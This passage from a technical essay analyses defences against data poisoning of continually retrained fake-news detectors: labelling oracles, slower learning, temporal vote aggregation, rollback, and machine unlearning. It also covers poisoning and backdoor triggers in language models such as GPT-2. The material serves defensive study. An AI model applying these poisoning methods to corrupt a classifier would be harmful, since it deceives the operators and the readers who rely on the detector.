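Both centroid-based filters also need a clean starting set. Wang and colleagues assume the defender calculates the centroids from data the attacker can't alter. News drifts away from any fixed set, so unpoisoned articles gradually start to look like outliers. If the operator recalculates the centroids from recent articles, the attacker can shift them, as Kloft and Laskov's attacker shifted the average of web requests.

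### Labels from someone other than the publisher

With a labelling oracle, anyone may submit a text, but an independent person or program decides its label. This would stop the simplest attack on source-level labels. If a poorly rated outlet republished the reservoir report, an honest fact-checker would label the copy "genuine", and the copy would then support the correct verdict.

The attacker can still submit texts that are actually fake. They could invent a contamination at another reservoir and report it in the same sober style. The oracle would correctly label this story "fake", but its features would be close to those of the real report. Since the gradient (p − y)x depends only on features and label, the invented story would change the weights in almost the same way as a mislabelled copy of the real report.

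Wang and colleagues give a general condition for when an oracle works. Labelling an article "fake" moves the weights in a direction x, and labelling it "genuine" moves them in the direction −x. The attacker can combine only the directions that correctly labelled texts provide. If these all lie in a convex region that contains no point in the direction of the attacker's goal, no number of articles will reach that goal. If correctly labelled texts of every small size exist in exactly that direction, the attack is fast. Wang and colleagues didn't test the oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions for their data.

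An oracle slows learning more than a filter does, because the detector can't learn from an article until the oracle has labelled it. To save effort, an operator could use outlet ratings for most articles and ask a person only about those whose label strongly contradicts the current model's prediction. When the news really changed, many unpoisoned articles would meet that condition, so the review queue would be longest when quick updates mattered most.

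### Letting each article move the model less

Instead of rejecting articles, an operator can reduce the effect of all of them with a lower learning rate, a stronger penalty on large weights or added random noise. Bose and colleagues choose such settings by minimising

(loss without an attack) + κ × (upper limit on the loss under the worst attack)

averaged over many simulated kinds of data. The constant κ states how much ordinary performance the operator will give up for safety. The upper limit is the one described earlier for adaptive attackers, so the method works only for simple models.

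Estimating an average, one of their test problems, shows what a lower learning rate buys. Without noise or a penalty, the update is

estimate ← (1 − η) × estimate + η × new value

With η = 0.1, the estimate covers 90% of the distance to a changed average after 22 examples. With η = 0.01, it takes 230 examples, but one poisoned example moves the estimate only a tenth as far. Slower learning therefore protects against a short burst of poison. It does little against a steady supply, because if a fixed fraction of all examples is poisoned with the same value, the estimate settles on average at the same wrong level for either η.

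### A vote among models from different months

Temporal aggregation, the defence that Wang and Feizi propose, limits how long an attacker can act rather than how many articles the attacker can poison. The operator divides the data into periods, such as months, and trains a separate model on each. The latest k models then vote on every article. Each update requires only one new model, because the operator keeps the old ones.

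Wang and Feizi describe an attack by its earliness and its duration. Earliness is the number of periods from the first poisoned article to the end of data collection, and duration is the number of periods from the first poisoned article to the last. Both counts include the starting and ending periods. An attack that ran from March to May has a duration of three months, and if data collection ended in August, its earliness is six months.

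Suppose that an attack began m months ago, with m smaller than k. It can have affected only the m newest models, so the other k − m are sound. In the worst case, all m newest models vote against the current verdict. Let A be the number of older models that support the verdict and B the number that oppose it. The verdict is certain to hold if

A ≥ B + m for "genuine"

A ≥ B + m + 1 for "fake"

The extra vote arises because ties go to the label with the lower number, and "genuine" is 0.

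Take twelve monthly models and an attack that began three months ago:

| Vote of the nine older models | Worst case with all twelve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 2 | 7 to 5 | The verdict holds |
| 6 to 3 | 6 to 6 | "Genuine" holds, "fake" can be overturned |
| 5 to 4 | 5 to 7 | The verdict can be overturned |

The condition doesn't include the number of planted articles, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker added a million articles in those three months or kept others from being collected. It does assume that an attacker can't backdate an article. Bose and colleagues point out that Wang and Feizi consider an attacker who poisons a finished dataset and doesn't react to the model. The proof seems to cover adaptive attackers too, since it allows the affected months to contain anything.

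The guarantee is weaker for attacks that may already have ended, because the attacker could have chosen any three consecutive months, including three whose models happened to support the verdict. Training each model on more than one month of data weakens the guarantee further. If every model uses the latest three months of data, a three-month attack can affect five models.

An operator can calculate both guarantees for each article from the votes alone. A network could therefore flag an article automatically only if no attack less than, say, four months old could have caused the verdict, and send the rest to a person.

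Wang and Feizi tested the method on the HuffPost headlines described earlier, with 20 combinations of settings. With 24 models, each trained on one month, a sizable share of the test headlines was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier and against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The best clean accuracy was only 54%, so the models misclassified many headlines even without an attack, leaving no correct prediction to protect. Adding more models to the vote lowered clean accuracy slightly but greatly increased protection.

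These figures are close to the maximum for any vote of this kind. Even if all the older models agree, the newest 12 of 24 can at most force a tie, but the newest 13 can outvote the rest. However, the benchmark sorts headlines into 41 categories, and a detector with two labels might do better or worse.

The method works particularly well against an attack that uses copies of the target. Nobody can copy the reservoir report before the newspaper publishes it, so if the report is two weeks old, the copies can have reached only the newest model or two. An attacker who plants other confidently classified articles could start a year in advance, but would have to know which kind of article to attack long before the story broke.

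### When the older models know nothing

The older models resist a recent attack because they were not trained on any recent articles, but this also keeps them from learning about recent events. Suppose a new kind of fake story appears and every existing model classifies it as genuine. The operator labels the stories correctly from the first day, and each new monthly model learns to recognise them. With twelve models, a "fake" verdict needs seven votes, so the detector is wrong for almost seven months. With 24 models, the verdict needs thirteen votes and the delay is almost thirteen months.

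The delay follows from the guarantee. Twelve unanimous models protect a "genuine" verdict against up to six months of new labels, whether those labels are false or correct. The vote reflects only that new models disagree with old ones, so it would give the same result for the pneumonia report that was genuine in 2021 and fake in 2023 as for a sustained attack on a true report.

How often this matters depends on how much of what the detector learned still applies to new stories. The random forests of Horne and colleagues relied mainly on style and lost accuracy slowly, so the votes of older versions would probably still be right on most new stories. A detector that relies on names and subjects would be affected more. The small average loss of accuracy in the HuffPost tests is only weakly reassuring, because the earlier accuracy table showed that old data can greatly reduce accuracy in one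 category while barely changing the average.

Shorter periods reduce both the delay and the protection. With twelve weekly models, the detector could adopt a new "fake" verdict after seven weeks, but an attacker would also need only seven weeks. Each model would also train on less data. In Horne and colleagues' comparison of 32 outlets, each week had roughly 2,600 articles, which may be enough for a simple model but includes few articles about any one event.

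An operator could also send a story to a fact-checker, instead of flagging it automatically, when the newest model classifies it as fake but the vote does not. The detector would then react to new events within one period, but fact-checkers would have to review every disagreement. An attacker could fill their queue by planting articles that cause many disagreements.

The extra computation is moderate. Wang and Feizi's monthly models all shared the language model RoBERTa, so classifying a headline required only one pass through it. Fully separate neural networks would multiply that work by the number of models that vote.

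### Memory length and pauses in retraining

Operators who keep a single model can still choose how far back its training articles go. Horne and colleagues' random forest performed almost as well when trained on eight weeks of articles as when trained on all past articles, so the choice can depend largely on which attack the operator fears more.

Blocking attacks are the main reason to give a detector a longer memory. Horne and colleagues suggest that the system should detect when the supply of data falls, and either stop retraining or extend its memory to older articles. They also suggest replacing the missing outlets with others that have similar ratings.

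In quiet times, pausing retraining for eight weeks would lower ROC AUC by only about 0.015, based on the rate at which the static forest declined. But a predictable pause lets attackers trigger it. A few prolific outlets could withhold their articles until retraining stopped, then start padding their stories with mainstream text, a tactic that did lasting damage only to the static forest.

Lengthening the memory can also bring back poison that had already aged out. In the earlier example, an attacker planted 400 articles in weeks 11 to 14, and a four-week memory was free of them by week 18. If in week 20 the operator extended the memory to twelve weeks, all 400 would return and raise the poison share from zero to 3.2%. The operator should therefore recheck old articles before readmitting them, using whatever it has learned about outlets since.

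### Checks before release and rollback

An operator can test each new model before it replaces the old one by comparing the two models' scores on individual articles, since ROC AUC can miss a targeted attack. A person would then review the articles whose scores changed most. With 8,000 recent articles, reviewing the top 1% means reading 80 after each update. Retraining on honest news also changes scores, so most of the 80 changes would probably be harmless.

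A defender who checked only for changed verdicts would miss an attack in progress. If the target's p rose from 0.2 to 0.48, the detector would still classify it as genuine, but a few more planted articles would get it flagged. Tian and Rizoiu measured a shift of this kind when they trained language models on false statements about capital cities. In 15 of 33 cases, their smallest model still preferred the true capital to the false one, so a test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the change. The true capital's average lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token (a word or part of a word).

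With source-level labels, the operator can also try to find which outlet caused a change by refitting the model, leaving out one outlet at a time, and checking which omission restores the old score. This takes only modest computing for 32 outlets and a simple model. It would work less well if several outlets had planted the same article, since removing one would leave the others' copies in place.

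If a poisoned model is already in use, the operator can roll back to an earlier version. In the example, an operator who discovers the attack in week 18 would restore the model from week 10. The old verdict on the target returns at once, but the detector loses everything it learned in the following eight weeks, including what it learned about new events.

Rollback alone is also temporary, because the planted articles are still in the store and the next retraining would bring the wrong verdict back. If the operator knows when the attack happened but can't identify the articles, they can leave out all of weeks 11 to 14. An eight-week store in week 18 would then shrink from 8,000 clean articles to 4,000. Temporal aggregation makes this easier, because the operator can remove the models for the affected periods from the vote and keep the rest. Either way, the operator has to save old models and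 record each article's arrival date.

### Removing poisoned articles by unlearning

Once the operator has identified every planted article, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. This is quick for a logistic regression or a random forest, but it can take a lot of computation for a large neural network. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that try to remove the effect of chosen training data without a full retraining.

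In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned samples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews, with 1.5% of the training data poisoned in the main experiments. No method matched retraining without the poisoned samples across the different attacks, and some worked on one model but failed on the other. For example, gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the unwanted samples, reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

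Most of that poison slightly altered inputs, whereas attackers of news detectors would mainly exploit labels. *MUBox* (2025) tested flipped labels on an image classifier with 50,000 training images. When 2,500 labels were wrong, some methods restored accuracy on new images but still reproduced the false labels. Others removed the false labels but damaged the classifier. Five methods did reasonably well at both removing the labels and preserving accuracy. With 5,000 wrong labels, a method that had failed on the smaller attack gave the best balance. An operator who doesn't know the size of the attack would have trouble choosing a method.

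These experiments assume that the defender has found all the poison. Suppose a store of about 10,000 articles contains six correct reports of an event and 100 planted copies labelled "fake", and the model can fit this group separately. The operator finds and deletes 80 of the copies. After a full refit, p is still 20/26, or 0.77, and the detector still flags the report. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining also failed when 1% of the training data had been manipulated and the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated data.

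Unlearning can do better than retraining when the defender has found only some of the poison, at least against triggers. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter much more to the identified poison than to the other data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that SSD removed one kind of backdoor when the defender had identified only a tenth of the manipulated samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved SSD in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. They note that retraining can bring a trigger back through the samples that nobody has found.

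SSD may work so well here because a trigger uses weights that matter little for ordinary data. The reservoir report has no trigger and shares most of its features with other genuine news, so weakening the weights behind its wrong verdict could also change verdicts on other articles. This is consistent with *MUBox*, where removing flipped labels with SSD lowered the classifier's accuracy.

Attackers can also target the unlearning process itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes training data designed to make removal slow. Some unlearning methods take longer to remove some samples than others, so an attacker who plants slow-to-remove samples can eliminate the time savings the operator hoped for.

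Unlearning could also make routine updates faster. In *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues (2026) moved a memory window forward in two ways, either retraining on the whole window after each new batch or unlearning the oldest batch and training on the newest. On simple images, the unlearning method took about 2.1 seconds per batch and full retraining about 6.5.

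The faster method also recovered sooner when the images suddenly became noisy or clear. It recovered more slowly when the meaning of the labels changed, which is closer to real drift in news. In one such test it needed 47 batches, compared with 13 for full retraining. Small errors also build up with each approximate removal. Woźniak and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the window length, and they recommend occasional full retraining. They didn't test poisoned data, but these errors might let a planted article keep some influence after it has left the window.

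### Whether later clean training repairs the damage

The easiest response to an attack is to keep retraining as usual and let clean articles correct the model. Recent evidence suggests that, for models that continue training from their old weights, whether this works depends on the kind of damage.

Pawelczyk and colleagues included this approach among their eight methods, continuing the training on the clean samples alone. It worked well against poison that had lowered the image classifier's general accuracy:

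| Poisoned images | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after further clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% |

The comparison model, retrained without the poison, reached 89.2%. But the same treatment usually failed against targeted poison, even though the classifier's overall accuracy stayed high.

The gradient explains much of this difference. A model with poor general accuracy makes large errors on clean samples, so each one changes the weights substantially. After a targeted attack, the model still classifies nearly all clean samples correctly, so their errors p − y are close to zero and further training barely changes the weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues add two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poison shifts the model further than the same number of ordinary samples does, so undoing the shift takes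 more steps. The shift is also almost at right angles to the directions in which clean samples move the weights.

Clean training on the same subject is more likely to work, as in the earlier experiment where true statements suppressed false capitals. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the corrected models could use the facts in a guessing game. A model answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities.

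In one version, false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they finished the game with the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Models never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. In another version, the training data contained both the false statements and the true ones, and the models scored 82.7% after correction, down from 88.8%. A publisher who plants articles usually can't remove the honest ones, so the second version is closer to the attack on a news detector. The comparison comes from one small language model, with three runs for the first version.

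A detector repaired to judge the reservoir report correctly could therefore still give a high p to a follow-up report on the same reservoir. The operator would have to test related articles too, including ones nobody had complained about.

The findings also suggest that if the planted articles are copies of a genuine report, the operator can correct their labels to "genuine" instead of deleting them. The copies have exactly the features whose weights the attack changed, so training on them corrects those weights more directly than training on other clean articles would. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise conclude that complete removal requires updates that use the poisoned samples themselves. Someone would have to judge each article individually, because an invented story in the same style should keep the label "fake". Leaving many relabelled copies in the store would also give one report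 far more influence than its neighbours, so the operator should delete them once the verdict has recovered and the model has been fully refitted.
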